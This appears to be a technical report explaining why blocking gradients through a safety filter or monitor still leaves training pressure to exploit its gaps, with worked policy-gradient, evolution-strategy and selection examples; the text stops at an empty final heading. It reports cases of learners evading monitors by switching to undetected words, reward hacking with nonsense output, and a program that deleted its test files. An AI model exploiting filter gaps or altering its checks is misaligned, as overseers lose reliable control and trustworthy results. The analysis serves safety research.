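# Why zero gradient through a filter does not remove optimisation pressure on it

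## What a filter is and why a blocked gradient seems to protect it

In machine learning, a filter is a component that passes, blocks or replaces a learning system's outputs before they take effect. Robotics engineers put one around a robot's controller so that the robot does not crash while it learns, and developers of language models use filters to catch answers that break a rule. A common view is that a filter is safe as long as no gradient passes through it, because training then cannot push the system to exploit the filter's mistakes. Whether this is true depends on how the system learns and on what "push" means.

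### Policy, reward and filter

A policy is a learning system that assigns a probability to each output it could produce in a given situation, then draws one output using those probabilities. Its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine the probabilities. The reward is a number that scores what happened after the output took effect. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that change the weights so that the policy gets more reward.

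*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a kind of filter common in robotics, an automatic mechanism that monitors the state of the system and modifies the intended action when it detects a risk. It needs a fallback policy that supplies a safe action and a rule for when to use it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the simplest version. A check φ(*s*, *a*) takes the state *s* and the policy's proposed action *a*. If φ(*s*, *a*) = 1, the system executes *a*. Otherwise it executes a replacement ψ(*s*), which may be a random draw from the actions that pass the check or the output of a failsafe controller. The policy's probabilities are for the proposed action, but the reward comes from the executed action, which may be the replacement.

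Engineers can add a filter only when the system goes into use, or they can also keep it on during training, which is the case discussed here. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives the usual reason for filtering during training: the system can explore within a safe set while the filter overrides any unsafe action it proposes. The drawback is that the system never interacts with the world directly. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) observes that the learning algorithm in effect operates in the environment as modified by the filter.

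An exact filter is computed from a specified safe set, so it makes no mistakes relative to that specification. A learned filter is a model trained on labelled examples, so it can make mistakes. A gap is a set of outputs or situations that the designers meant the filter to stop but that it lets through.

The rest of this report uses a small example in which a policy faces the same situation repeatedly and has three possible outputs. The rules permit output A, which earns a reward of 0.5. They forbid output B, and the filter blocks it, so it has no effect and earns 0. They also forbid output C, but the filter fails to recognise it, so it takes effect and earns 1. C is the gap in the filter, and its reward includes no penalty for breaking the rules.

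### Where the intuition comes from

A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each weight, and each derivative is the rate at which some score changes as that weight changes. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, gives the example of a program that renders an image from a shape stored in a neural network, in which the derivative of the red channel of pixel 287 with respect to weight 98,528 might be −0.3472. Training uses these derivatives to move every weight a little in the direction that improves the picture. Backpropagation computes them all in one forward and one backward pass through the program, using the chain rule at each step. Changing each weight slightly in turn and re-running the program would give the same answer, but it would take 1,000,001 runs for a million weights.

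A stop-gradient treats a quantity as a constant on the backward pass. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an operation that leaves the quantity's value unchanged on the forward pass and sets its derivative to zero on the backward pass. The chain rule multiplies derivatives together, so a single zero cancels any gradient that would have flowed further back. The variable inside the stop-gradient therefore receives no gradient, as *Flexible and Efficient Surrogate Gradient Modeling with Forward Gradient Injection* (2024) explains. Practitioners use the operation routinely, and PyTorch, a widely used programming library, calls it "detach".

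Supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known correct answers, is where the protective effect is easiest to see. Take a model with a single weight *w* that predicts *y* = *wx* for an input *x*, when the correct answer is *t*. Its loss, the score that training tries to lower, is the squared error. Now add a checker *c* that charges a penalty for suspicious-looking predictions:

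*L* = (*y* − *t*)² + *c*(*y*)

The derivative of *L* with respect to *w* is 2(*y* − *t*)*x* + *c*′(*y*)*x*, where *c*′ is the slope of the penalty. Let *w* = 1, *x* = 1 and *t* = 3, so the error term contributes −4. Suppose the checker has a flaw that makes its penalty fall by 1 for each unit *y* rises, when a sound checker's penalty would stay flat. The flaw contributes another −1, which brings the total to −5, so training raises *w* faster than the error term alone would, and the extra increase exploits the flaw.

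Wrapping *c*(*y*) in a stop-gradient leaves the value of the loss unchanged, but the derivative becomes −4, which is also what a sound checker would have given. The flaw therefore cannot affect the update of *w*, and if the checker has weights of its own, the loss does not change them either. In this setting, a blocked gradient does protect the checker. The update uses the slope of the penalty, not its size, and the stop-gradient removes that slope, so no information about the checker reaches *w*.

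(The stop-gradient does have a cost. The resulting update is what Shen and colleagues call a semi-gradient: it no longer follows the slope of the loss as written, and it may not be the gradient of any loss at all, in which case training can go round in a loop without getting anywhere. Much of their paper works out when this does not happen.)

Byrnes makes the safety argument explicitly for a model that learns to predict and might stumble on a way to corrupt its own training signal. His example is row-hammering, in which a program accesses memory in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring cells. Nobody would write a training procedure that differentiates through row-hammering, so he argues that backpropagation is as likely to drop such an exploit as to keep and improve it. He says that trial-and-error learning, however, "would absolutely keep it and improve it", as would numerical differentiation,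 which nudges weights and re-runs the model. His claim is therefore limited to backpropagation on a prediction task, and the general belief about filters leaves out that condition.

The condition matters because a policy that learns to act lacks what made the checker example work. Abram Demski (2019) explains in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that a predictor gets its gradients "for free", since the correct answer shows which way to move. A system that acts receives feedback only on the action it took, and does not find out what another action would have earned. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) also point out in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* that backpropagation is sufficient only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the weights. The three-output system meets neither requirement, because the policy draws its output at random and the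 filter jumps from "pass" to "block" with nothing in between.

If the gradient through a filter is zero, any optimisation pressure on the filter has to come through another signal. *Backprop-Q* (Xu, Zu and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes first-order signals, which are gradients, from zero-order signals, which are the values that functions return. A stop-gradient sets the gradient to zero but does not change the value.

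The same intuition appears in recent work on reinforcement learning for language models. In *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward a model for each step of its written reasoning according to how much the step raises the model's own log-probability of the correct answer, measured as the value after the step minus the value before it. A model could in principle gain by manipulating the "before" value, so they put a stop-gradient on it to prevent this kind of reward hacking. That value is a baseline for the reward and not a filter, so the case is only loosely similar, but it shows how little a stop-gradient removes. The "before" value no longer contributes a derivative of its own, but it still counts in the reward, and the update keeps a REINFORCE term, which multiplies a measure of relative reward by the derivative of the log-probability of the sampled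 output.

### Four things that "pressure on the filter" can mean

Arguments about filters go astray partly because people use "pressure" for at least four different effects.

In the most literal case, **the filter's own weights change**. Suppose engineers train a learned filter on the same reward as the policy. C earns 1 when it passes and 0 when the filter blocks it, so the gradient would make the filter pass C more readily and the gap would widen. A stop-gradient on the filter's output blocks this gradient, but the filter can still change if it shares weights with the policy. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar case. It detaches a set of weighting factors from one of its losses and notes that this removes only the direct gradient from that loss, while the factors still change through reinforcement learning and through parameters they share with the rest of the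 model. An exact filter computed from a fixed rule has no trainable weights, so it does not have this problem.

Pressure can also mean that **the policy moves toward outputs that pass wrongly**. The filter does not change, but the policy shifts from A to C. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) includes a toy example in which a small language model can raise its reward by using certain words. A monitor, which scores outputs for misbehaviour, detects "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but misses "indeed", which corresponds to output C. Without any intervention, the trained model used both "indeed" and "actually" frequently. When the researchers penalised or filtered the detected cases, the model kept using such words, but almost exclusively the undetectable forms.

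A policy whose outputs affect what happens next can also **move toward situations where the filter is weak**. In a two-step version of the example, the filter blocks both B and C in a strict situation but lets C through in a lax one. The first output either earns 0.5 and leads to the strict situation, or earns 0.3 and leads to the lax one. The best total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 through the strict situation and 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 through the lax one. Whether a learner finds the higher-reward route depends on whether it credits the first step with what the second one earned. Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) argues that supervised learning mostly does not. If a network accepts a small loss on one example to make a later one easier, the later gain does not specifically reinforce whatever produced the manipulation, and the small loss counts against it. Reinforcement learning tracks what helps across time,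 so it can favour the lax route. Demski labels this argument rough intuition, and it is not a proof, but it explains why experience with supervised learning leads people to underrate the effect.

Finally, *Safety Filtering While Training* raises the possibility that **the policy comes to depend on the filter** and so performs badly without it. This can happen without any gap, and it is not necessarily a fault if the filter stays on in use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), for example, trains robot policies inside a filter so that they learn to cooperate with it.

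Of these effects, a stop-gradient directly addresses only changes to the filter's own weights. The rest are changes in the policy, which has its own weights and its own source of updates.

### A definition that does not presuppose the answer

To find out whether a stop-gradient removes pressure, we need a definition of pressure that does not mention gradients. We can get one by comparing the actual filter with a hypothetical filter that is identical except that it also blocks C.

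| Output | Under the rules | Reward with the actual filter | Reward with a filter that also blocks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | permitted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | forbidden | 0 | 0 |
| C | forbidden | 1 | 0 |

Hold everything else fixed: the policy's current weights, the way the system computes reward, the learning method. Work out the update that training would make, on average, with the actual filter, and then the update it would make with the filter that has no gap. Optimisation pressure on the filter is the difference between the two:

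pressure = (update with the actual filter) − (update with the gap closed)

"Update" here covers whatever change the method makes, so the definition applies equally to methods that compute no gradient.

The subtraction isolates the effect of the gap. The policy will learn to avoid B under either filter, which is not exploitation, so that effect cancels. Any dependence that would develop equally around a flawless filter also cancels. If C slipped through but earned nothing, the two reward columns would be identical and the pressure would be zero, because a gap that earns no reward gives training nothing to reinforce. The definition also agrees with the intuition where the intuition is sound, as in the checker example. With the stop-gradient in place, the derivative was −4 with or without the flaw, a difference of zero. Without the stop-gradient, it was −5 with the flaw and −4 without it.

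The table shows that the three-output policy with the highest reward always produces C under the actual filter, but would always produce A if the gap were closed.

A stop-gradient on a filter prevents training from changing the filter's weights by that route. But if the policy learns from the reward earned after filtering, the filter is still under optimisation pressure, because training reinforces high-reward outputs that get past it, whether or not the filter is differentiable.

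## The policy-gradient derivation, in which the filter's derivative never appears

Policy-gradient methods change a policy's weights in a direction that raises its average reward. Finding that direction means differentiating the average reward with respect to the weights. The standard derivation takes four lines of algebra and never differentiates the filter, even though the filter lies between the weights and the reward.

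### The derivation for a single output

Write *θ* for the policy's weights and *π*(*a*; *θ*) for the probability that the policy proposes action *a*. The filter is a function *F*, so the executed action is *F*(*a*), and *R* gives the reward for the executed action. The average reward *J* is the sum, over every action the policy could propose, of the probability of proposing it times the reward it leads to:

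*J*(*θ*) = *E*[*R*(*F*(*a*))] = Σ *π*(*a*; *θ*) *R*(*F*(*a*))

We want ∇*J*, the gradient of *J* with respect to *θ*. Start by moving the derivative inside the sum:

∇*J* = Σ ∇( *π*(*a*; *θ*) *R*(*F*(*a*)) )

For any particular proposed action, *R*(*F*(*a*)) is a fixed number. Changing the weights changes how often the policy proposes *a*, but has no effect on what happens once it has proposed it. The derivative therefore acts only on the probability:

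∇*J* = Σ *R*(*F*(*a*)) ∇*π*(*a*; *θ*)

This is correct but awkward to use, since a learner cannot try every action. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log *π* = ∇*π*/*π*, so we can replace ∇*π* with *π* ∇log *π*. That puts a probability back in front of each term, which turns the sum into an average over actions that the policy actually draws:

∇*J* = *E*[ *R*(*F*(*a*)) ∇log *π*(*a*; *θ*) ]

This is the score-function estimator. To use it, the learner draws an action, lets the filter do whatever it does, reads off the reward, and multiplies that number by the gradient of the log-probability of the action it proposed. Averaged over many draws, the result is the true gradient. Neither the derivative of *R* nor the derivative of *F* appears anywhere. The filter enters only through the number *R*(*F*(*a*)), and a stop-gradient leaves that number as it was. (If the filter replaces a blocked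 action with a random safe one, *R*(*F*(*a*)) stands for the average reward over the possible replacements, and the rest of the argument is the same.)

Several groups derived this estimator independently in the 1960s, according to the survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019). Williams (1992) brought it into reinforcement learning with neural networks in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. He called his family of algorithms REINFORCE, which abbreviates the update rule "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is the derivative of the log-probability. Williams proved that the average update never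 points against the gradient of expected reward, and that it equals the learning rate times that gradient when all weights share one learning rate. His proof, like the derivation above, relies on the fact that the weights affect the reward only through the output.

We can now write down the optimisation pressure on a filter for this method. With *G* for the same filter with its gap closed, the difference between the two updates is, up to the learning rate,

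pressure = *E*[ ( *R*(*F*(*a*)) − *R*(*G*(*a*)) ) ∇log *π*(*a*; *θ*) ]

The bracket is zero for every action that the two filters treat alike, so only actions in the gap contribute, each in proportion to how often the policy proposes it and how much extra reward it gets by passing. This holds whether or not *F* is differentiable.

The derivation's conditions fall mostly on the policy. Mohamed and colleagues require the probabilities to vary smoothly with the weights, and the product of probability and reward to be well enough behaved that one can swap the derivative and the sum (or the integral, for continuous actions). They also require that changing the weights does not change which actions are possible. Their counterexample is a policy that draws uniformly between 0 and *θ* and earns a reward equal to the number it draws. The average reward is *θ*/2, so the true derivative is +1/2, but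 the score-function formula gives −1/2 because it misses the new actions that become possible when *θ* grows. Gaussian and softmax policies avoid this problem. A Gaussian policy gives every real number some probability density, and a softmax policy, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, gives every option a probability above zero.

The survey also writes this gradient as the covariance between the reward and ∇log *π*, which helps explain how a learner can move towards a gap in the filter without any information about the filter's slope. The learner varies its behaviour at random and checks which variations go together with higher reward. Williams similarly describes his algorithms as measuring the correlation between local variations in behaviour and the resulting variations in performance. Measuring this correlation requires only outcomes, so the filter can be a neural network,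 a lookup table or a person with a veto.

### Which parts have to be differentiable

Schulman and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general rule. They draw the calculation as a stochastic computation graph, in which some nodes are deterministic functions of their inputs and others are random draws whose probabilities depend on their inputs. For the filtered policy, the graph runs from the weights to the action probabilities, the drawn action, the filter and finally the reward. Every link from the weights up to the first random draw must be differentiable. If all paths from the weights to a later node pass through a random draw, that node can be any function, including a discontinuous one, and if it is itself random, we don't need to know its probabilities. Schulman and colleagues note that this matters particularly for reinforcement learning, where the dynamics or the reward are often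 discontinuous.

The filter acts after the policy samples an action, so it is outside the part of the graph that training differentiates.

Programmers rarely code the estimator by hand. They write a substitute objective, which Schulman and colleagues call a surrogate loss, and let the software differentiate it. For a single action, this objective is the log-probability of the action times the reward it earned, with the reward held constant. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018) describe this in *DiCE* as severing the reward's dependence on the weights, and they show that the first derivative is still correct. A programmer who trains a policy this way has in effect already put a stop-gradient on the reward, and therefore on the filter and everything else that determines the reward. Since no gradient passes through the filter, adding another stop-gradient there changes nothing.

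There is one case in which it does change something. Suppose that the filter itself depends on *θ*, perhaps because it shares some layers with the policy. The reward for a given action then also varies with the weights, and the gradient has two terms:

∇*J* = *E*[ *R*(*F*(*a*; *θ*)) ∇log *π*(*a*; *θ*) + ∇*R*(*F*(*a*; *θ*)) ]

A stop-gradient removes the term ∇*R*(*F*(*a*; *θ*)), through which training would directly alter the filter. The score-function term remains, and it moves the policy towards outputs that already pass the filter.

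(Foerster and colleagues were interested in a different consequence of treating rewards as constants. Some methods need second derivatives, for instance when one learner takes account of how another will learn, and differentiating the surrogate loss again can then give the wrong answer. In their small example, where the reward depends directly on the weight, the correct second derivative is −4 and the surrogate method gives −2. Ordinary policy-gradient training uses only the first derivative, so the error does not arise there.)

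### Many steps

Most reinforcement learning involves a sequence of actions, each of which affects the next situation. The extension is short. Let *s* be the current state, and let *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *e*) be the probability that executing action *e* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. With a filter in place, the executed action is *F*(*s*, *a*). Define a new transition rule and a new reward that take the proposed action as their input:

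*P*ᶠ(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *F*(*s*, *a*))

*R*ᶠ(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *F*(*s*, *a*))

These describe an ordinary environment with no filter, where the policy's experience is exactly the same as in the original environment with the filter on.

The probability of a whole sequence of states and actions is a product: the probability of the first state, then for each step the policy's probability of its action times the environment's probability of the next state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain *θ*, so they vanish when we differentiate, and the filter vanishes with them because it now sits inside *P*ᶠ. What remains is

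∇*J* = *E*[ Σ ∇log *π*(*a* | *s*; *θ*) × (total filtered reward from this step onwards) ]

where the sum runs over the steps. Williams proved a version of this for episodes that end in a single reward. He imagined a separate copy of the network for each time step, which turns one long episode into a single pass through a larger network, and then applied his one-step result. Schulman and colleagues obtain the version with rewards at every step from their general rule, and note that the sampled actions "block" the differentiable path from the weights to the rewards, so nobody has to differentiate through an unknown environment.

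Because each action gets credit for everything that follows it, training in the earlier two-step example moves the policy towards the situation with the higher expected total. Suppose the policy always produces A in the strict situation, for a total of 1.0, while in the lax one it produces C with probability *c* and A otherwise. The lax route then earns 0.3 + 0.5(1 − *c*) + *c* = 0.8 + 0.5*c* on average, so training steers the policy away from the lax situation until *c* exceeds 0.4. If the gap were closed, the lax route would earn only 0.8 − 0.5*c*. The gap therefore adds *c* to the route's value, which creates some pressure towards the lax situation whenever *c* is above zero, even if the net effect of training is still to steer the policy away from it.

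### A learner that differentiates the reward

The belief that a blocked gradient protects a filter is much closer to the truth for another way of estimating the gradient. The pathwise estimator treats the random draw as a fixed piece of noise that the policy transforms. For a Gaussian policy with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, it writes the action as *a* = *μ* + *σε*, where *ε* is a draw from a standard normal distribution. With *ε* held fixed, the action is an ordinary differentiable function of *μ*, and the chain rule gives

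(slope of *R*) × (slope of *F*) × (slope of *a* with respect to *μ*)

A stop-gradient on the filter sets the middle factor, and therefore the whole product, to zero. The policy then learns nothing from what happens downstream of the filter, including anything about the filter's gaps.

Williams also discussed this approach, under the heading of backpropagating through a random number generator. It works when one can write the output as a differentiable function of the policy's parameters and separate noise, as in the Gaussian case. It fails in general for a unit that outputs either 0 or 1, and likewise for a policy that chooses between A, B and C.

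When both estimators are available, they can disagree completely. Suppose a policy is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The filter blocks every action except those between 2 and 2.1, which it misses. Actions in that range earn 1 and all others earn 0.

Moving an action slightly changes nothing unless the action lies exactly on an edge of the slot, which has probability zero. Every draw therefore gives a derivative of 0, so the pathwise estimate, which averages these derivatives, is 0 for any number of draws.

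The true gradient is about 0.010, not 0. The average reward *J* is the probability of landing in the slot, which is about 0.0049. Its derivative with respect to the mean is *φ*(2) − *φ*(2.1), where *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve, or 0.0540 − 0.0440 = 0.010. The score-function estimator gives the same answer. For this policy, the derivative of log *π* with respect to the mean is (*a* − *μ*)/*σ*², which here equals *a*. About 0.49% of draws land in the slot and each contributes roughly 2.05, so the product is again 0.010. If the slot were closed, no action would earn any reward and the gradient would be 0, so the whole 0.010 is optimisation pressure towards the slot.

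The average reward can change smoothly with the mean even though each draw's reward changes only in jumps. If we fix a million values of *ε* and move the mean from 0 to 0.01, about 545 draws that were just below 2 enter the slot and about 444 that were just under 2.1 leave it at the top, for a net gain of about 101 rewards. Each of these draws had a zero derivative before the move, because its reward is constant except for a jump at each edge of the slot. Halving the movement of the mean roughly halves the number of draws that cross an edge, so the average changes smoothly. The pathwise estimator misses these crossings because it measures only how fast each draw's reward is changing at the current mean.

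Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, analyse the same effect in physical systems, where contact and friction cause jumps. Their simplest example is a reward that is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. All the pathwise samples are zero, so their measured variance is also zero and does not reveal that the estimate is wrong. They prove that with Gaussian noise on the actions, the score-function estimator is correct on average even if the dynamics and costs jump. Their corresponding proof for the pathwise estimator requires continuous dynamics and a continuously differentiable cost.

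Replacing each jump with a steep ramp makes the two estimators agree in principle, but Suh and colleagues show why this often fails in practice. If each edge of the slot becomes a ramp 0.001 wide, the slope there is 1,000 or −1,000, and the pathwise estimate is correct on average. But only about one draw in 10,000 lands on a ramp, so roughly nine out of ten batches of 1,000 draws contain only zeros. They call this "empirical bias". The estimate usually looks precise but is badly wrong, and on rare occasions it is enormous.

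It is not clear how often this matters outside such examples. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) mixed the two estimators at each time step, giving more weight to the less noisy one, and obtained strong results on standard robotics tasks without checking for discontinuities. They conclude that noise is the main difficulty in those tasks and that bias from discontinuities plays little part. But those tasks are control benchmarks and don't test hard filters, which put a discontinuity exactly where the reward changes most.

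Even a learner that relies on derivatives may be able to get a useful gradient despite the filter. Xu and colleagues propose training an auxiliary network, called a critic in reinforcement learning, to predict the eventual cost from the values drawn so far. They suggest that once the critic predicts well, the learner can use its derivatives as well. With a filter, a critic trained to predict the reward of proposed actions would learn that actions near 2.05 earn high reward, and its predicted reward would rise smoothly towards the gap. The policy could then follow the critic's gradient, which never passes through the filter. Xu and colleagues support their framework with theory but no experiments.

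### The three outputs in numbers

The same calculation for outputs A, B and C shows what the pressure looks like during training, which is less obvious than one might expect. Suppose the policy is a softmax over three adjustable scores, called logits, and currently produces A with probability 0.89, B with probability 0.10 and C with probability 0.01. The rewards after filtering are 0.5, 0 and 1, so

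*J* = 0.89 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.455

For a softmax, the derivative of log *π* with respect to an output's own logit is 1 minus that output's probability. The derivative with respect to any other output's logit is minus that other output's probability. When the policy draws C, the update to C's logit is 1 × 0.99. When it draws A, the update to C's logit is 0.5 × (−0.01), because rewarding A takes a little probability from everything else. Drawing B earns no reward, so it produces no update. Weighting these updates by how often each draw occurs gives an average change to C's logit of 0.0099 − 0.00445 = +0.00545. In general, each logit's gradient equals the output's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds *J*.

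| Output | Logit gradient with the actual filter | Logit gradient with C also blocked | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.04005 | +0.04895 | −0.0089 |
| B | −0.0455 | −0.0445 | −0.0010 |
| C | +0.00545 | −0.00445 | +0.0099 |

The pressure on C's logit is +0.0099, and all of it comes from the 1% of draws in which the policy produced C and the filter let it through. Those draws push C's logit up and the other two down.

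C nevertheless becomes rarer at first. In a softmax, an output gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average of all the logits. That average is rising at about 0.031, almost entirely because of A, which is common and earns slightly more than *J*. C's logit is rising at only 0.005. With a step size of 1, the first update cuts C's probability by about 2.6%, from 0.0100 to 0.0097. If C were blocked as well, the first update would cut it by about 4.3%, so the pressure is already present but at this point only slows C's decline.

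A stays ahead because the policy still produces B. While B is more likely than C, *J* stays below 0.5, so A's reward is above average. This advantage shrinks as B becomes rarer. C's probability starts to rise once B's has fallen to about twice C's, and when B becomes rarer than C, *J* rises above 0.5 and A's logit begins to fall.

If we follow the average update step by step, still with a step size of 1, the probability of C falls for about 90 steps, to a low of about 0.58%. It returns to its initial 1% around step 270. Its growth then accelerates, because the more often the policy produces C, the more often training reinforces it, and the probability passes 50% around step 400. This rise is hard to predict from the average reward, which climbs from 0.455 to almost 0.5 within the first 90 steps and then barely moves for another 200. Since a policy can earn at most 0.5 within the rules, the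 reward curve over this period looks just like that of a system that has learned the permitted behaviour and stopped changing.

So a quiet early phase is poor evidence that a filter is under no pressure, and a falling rate of violations is not much better. An observer who wanted to detect the pressure at this stage would have to compare the policy with one trained behind a filter without the gap, which is seldom available. How long the quiet lasts depends mainly on how rare C is. Once B has almost gone, the time C needs to take over is roughly 1 divided by its probability, so it would take about 1,000 steps from a probability of 0.001 and about a million from one in a million. (A later section describes a learned filter in the video game Road Runner, where the failure also came late.)

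These figures follow the average update, but a real training run follows random draws, and Williams warns that this can change the outcome. In a simple two-action algorithm of the REINFORCE type, the average update always moves towards the better action, but there is always some chance that the learner settles permanently on the worse one. He compares this to a random walk that drifts towards one of two absorbing barriers but can still end at the other. A policy that starts with C at 1% could likewise settle on A before it has drawn C often enough to learn from it. The filter's gap would then go unexploited by chance, even though there was pressure on the filter from the first update.

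## Selection without any gradient: evolution and best-of-n sampling

The score-function estimator doesn't differentiate the filter, but it does differentiate the log-probability of the policy's output. Evolution strategies, genetic algorithms and best-of-n sampling run no backward pass, so a stop-gradient has no effect on them. They still favour outputs that get through a gap in the filter when those outputs get a higher reward than the alternatives.

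### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy makes many slightly altered copies of a policy, measures the reward each copy earns, and moves the weights towards the copies that did well. Write *J*(*θ*) for the average reward, after filtering, of a policy with weights *θ*. Each copy has weights *θ* + *σε*, where *ε* is a list of standard normal draws, one for each weight, and *σ* sets the size of the changes. The learner multiplies each random change by the reward it led to and averages the results:

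(1/*σ*) *E*[ *J*(*θ* + *σε*) *ε* ]

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, derive this formula by applying the score-function estimator to the weights instead of the outputs. The altered weights are drawn from a normal distribution centred on *θ*, and the derivative of the log-density with respect to the centre is *ε*/*σ*. The formula is therefore the exact gradient of *E*[*J*(*θ* + *σε*)], the average reward over the distribution of altered weights, which they call a "Gaussian-blurred" version of the original objective. The blurred version is smooth even where *J* jumps, so neither the filter nor the policy has to be differentiable.

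*J* includes the filter, the policy, the environment and the scoring rule, and the algorithm uses only *J*'s value. Salimans and colleagues used this to spread training over more than a thousand parallel workers. The workers share their random seeds, so each can reconstruct the others' changes, and they need to exchange only the total reward from each episode. The filter's behaviour during an episode affects training only through that reward.

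With *J*ᶠ for the reward under the actual filter and *J*ᴳ for the reward with the gap closed, the pressure is

(1/*σ*) *E*[ ( *J*ᶠ(*θ* + *σε*) − *J*ᴳ(*θ* + *σε*) ) *ε* ]

so only copies that put something through the gap contribute. Take the earlier filter that misses actions between 2 and 2.1, and let the policy have a single weight, currently 0, which it always outputs as its action. The policy earns nothing, and a tiny change to the weight still earns nothing. But with *σ* = 1, some of the copies land in the slot, and the formula gives 0.010, as the score-function estimator did for a Gaussian policy. The randomness has moved from the action to the weight and the arithmetic has not changed.

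The result depends heavily on *σ*. With *σ* = 0.5, the slot is four standard deviations away and the gradient falls to about 0.00015. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explored this dependence in small two-dimensional landscapes. In one of them, a stretch of zero reward separates the starting slope from a better region. A method that measures the slope with tiny changes stopped at the edge of this stretch, as did an evolution strategy with small *σ*. An evolution strategy with *σ* = 0.18 crossed it because some of its copies landed on the far side. A filter that blocks everything around a gap creates the same kind of stretch, so an evolution strategy may still reach the gap.

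Large changes can also make a gap less attractive. In another of their landscapes, reward rises along a path that steadily narrows, and an evolution strategy with *σ* = 0.12 could not follow it far because too many copies fell off the sides. Similarly, with *σ* = 1, even a cloud centred exactly on the slot would land inside it only 4% of the time, so a broad range of permitted actions that reliably earned 0.1 would give a higher average reward. An evolution strategy therefore discounts exploits that need precisely tuned weights.

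Two of the effects distinguished earlier work differently here. A policy can move towards situations where the filter is weak without anyone working out which step deserves the credit, because each copy receives the total reward for the whole episode. Salimans and colleagues recommend the method for problems where actions have long-lasting effects. If the filter shares weights with the policy, a stop-gradient no longer protects even the filter's own weights, because the algorithm alters every weight in *θ*, including the shared ones. A change that makes the filter more lenient earns more reward, so the update moves towards it. To prevent this, engineers have to exclude the filter's weights from those the algorithm alters.

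### Evolution strategies on language models

Until recently, researchers used evolution strategies mainly on networks with at most a few million weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion weights, with only 30 altered copies of the model per update. On an arithmetic puzzle, evolution strategies beat two standard policy-gradient methods with every model they tried.

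One result from Qiu and colleagues seems to count against the argument here. They rewarded a model for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one, without checking whether the answers were right. GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt, sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols when the penalty for departing from the original model was zero or small. The evolution strategy had no such penalty and reached a similar reward, but never learned to produce nonsense. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the cloud of copies, since a policy that hacks the reward usually has few neighbours that also score well. They leave open the wider question of why the two methods behave so differently.

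The finding covers only one reward and one model, with four runs per setting. If the proposed explanation is right, the effect protects against fragile exploits, which the narrowing path penalises, but not against a gap that a policy can exploit under a wide range of weights. In the three-output example, any copy that produces C more often at A's expense earns more, and this doesn't require precise tuning.

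Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared the same two methods by training a 4-billion-weight model on four tasks in sequence. Accuracy was comparable, but the evolution strategy moved the weights about 90 to 110 times as far. They attribute most of this distance to a random walk. Updates are pure noise in directions that do not affect the reward, and the noise adds up over billions of weights.

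This drift averages zero whether or not the gap is open, so it does not put pressure on a filter. It would, however, hide the pressure in the weights, because a run with the gap and a run without it would differ mostly by noise. The outputs are a better place to look. The drift can also change behaviour that the reward does not measure. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy, while with GRPO it ended at 78.3%. Evolution strategies therefore do not seem to stay closer to the original model than GRPO in general, although Qiu and colleagues found that theirs did.

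### Genetic selection

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of variants, lets the variants that score well leave more copies, and adds random mutations. If the number of copies is proportional to reward, a variant's share of the next generation is

new share = old share × (its reward ÷ average reward)

Suppose a population starts with the same mix as the earlier policy, 89% A, 10% B and 1% C, so the average reward is again 0.455. After one generation, B is gone, A makes up 97.8% and C makes up 2.2%. C doubles relative to A every generation, so it passes half the population in the seventh generation and reaches 92% in the tenth. If the filter also blocked C, C would be gone after the first generation.

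The change in a variant's share is share × (reward − average) ÷ average. Almost the same expression appeared in the policy-gradient calculation, where probability × (reward − average) gave the change in an output's logit. Selection applies it to the share directly, so C grows from the start and there is no early phase in which it becomes rarer. (Generations and gradient steps are not comparable units, so the seven generations do not mean that selection is faster than the 400 steps of the earlier example.)

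Selection can put optimisation pressure on a filter even when the variants contain no adjustable numbers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, includes several about GenProg. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving the code until it passes a set of tests, which act as a filter on candidate repairs. For one sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One variant deleted the files, after which it and all its competitors received perfect scores.

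By deleting the files, the learner changed the filter itself, which is the one effect a stop-gradient is supposed to prevent. It made this change through the file system, with no gradient involved.

### A population that adapted to its screening test

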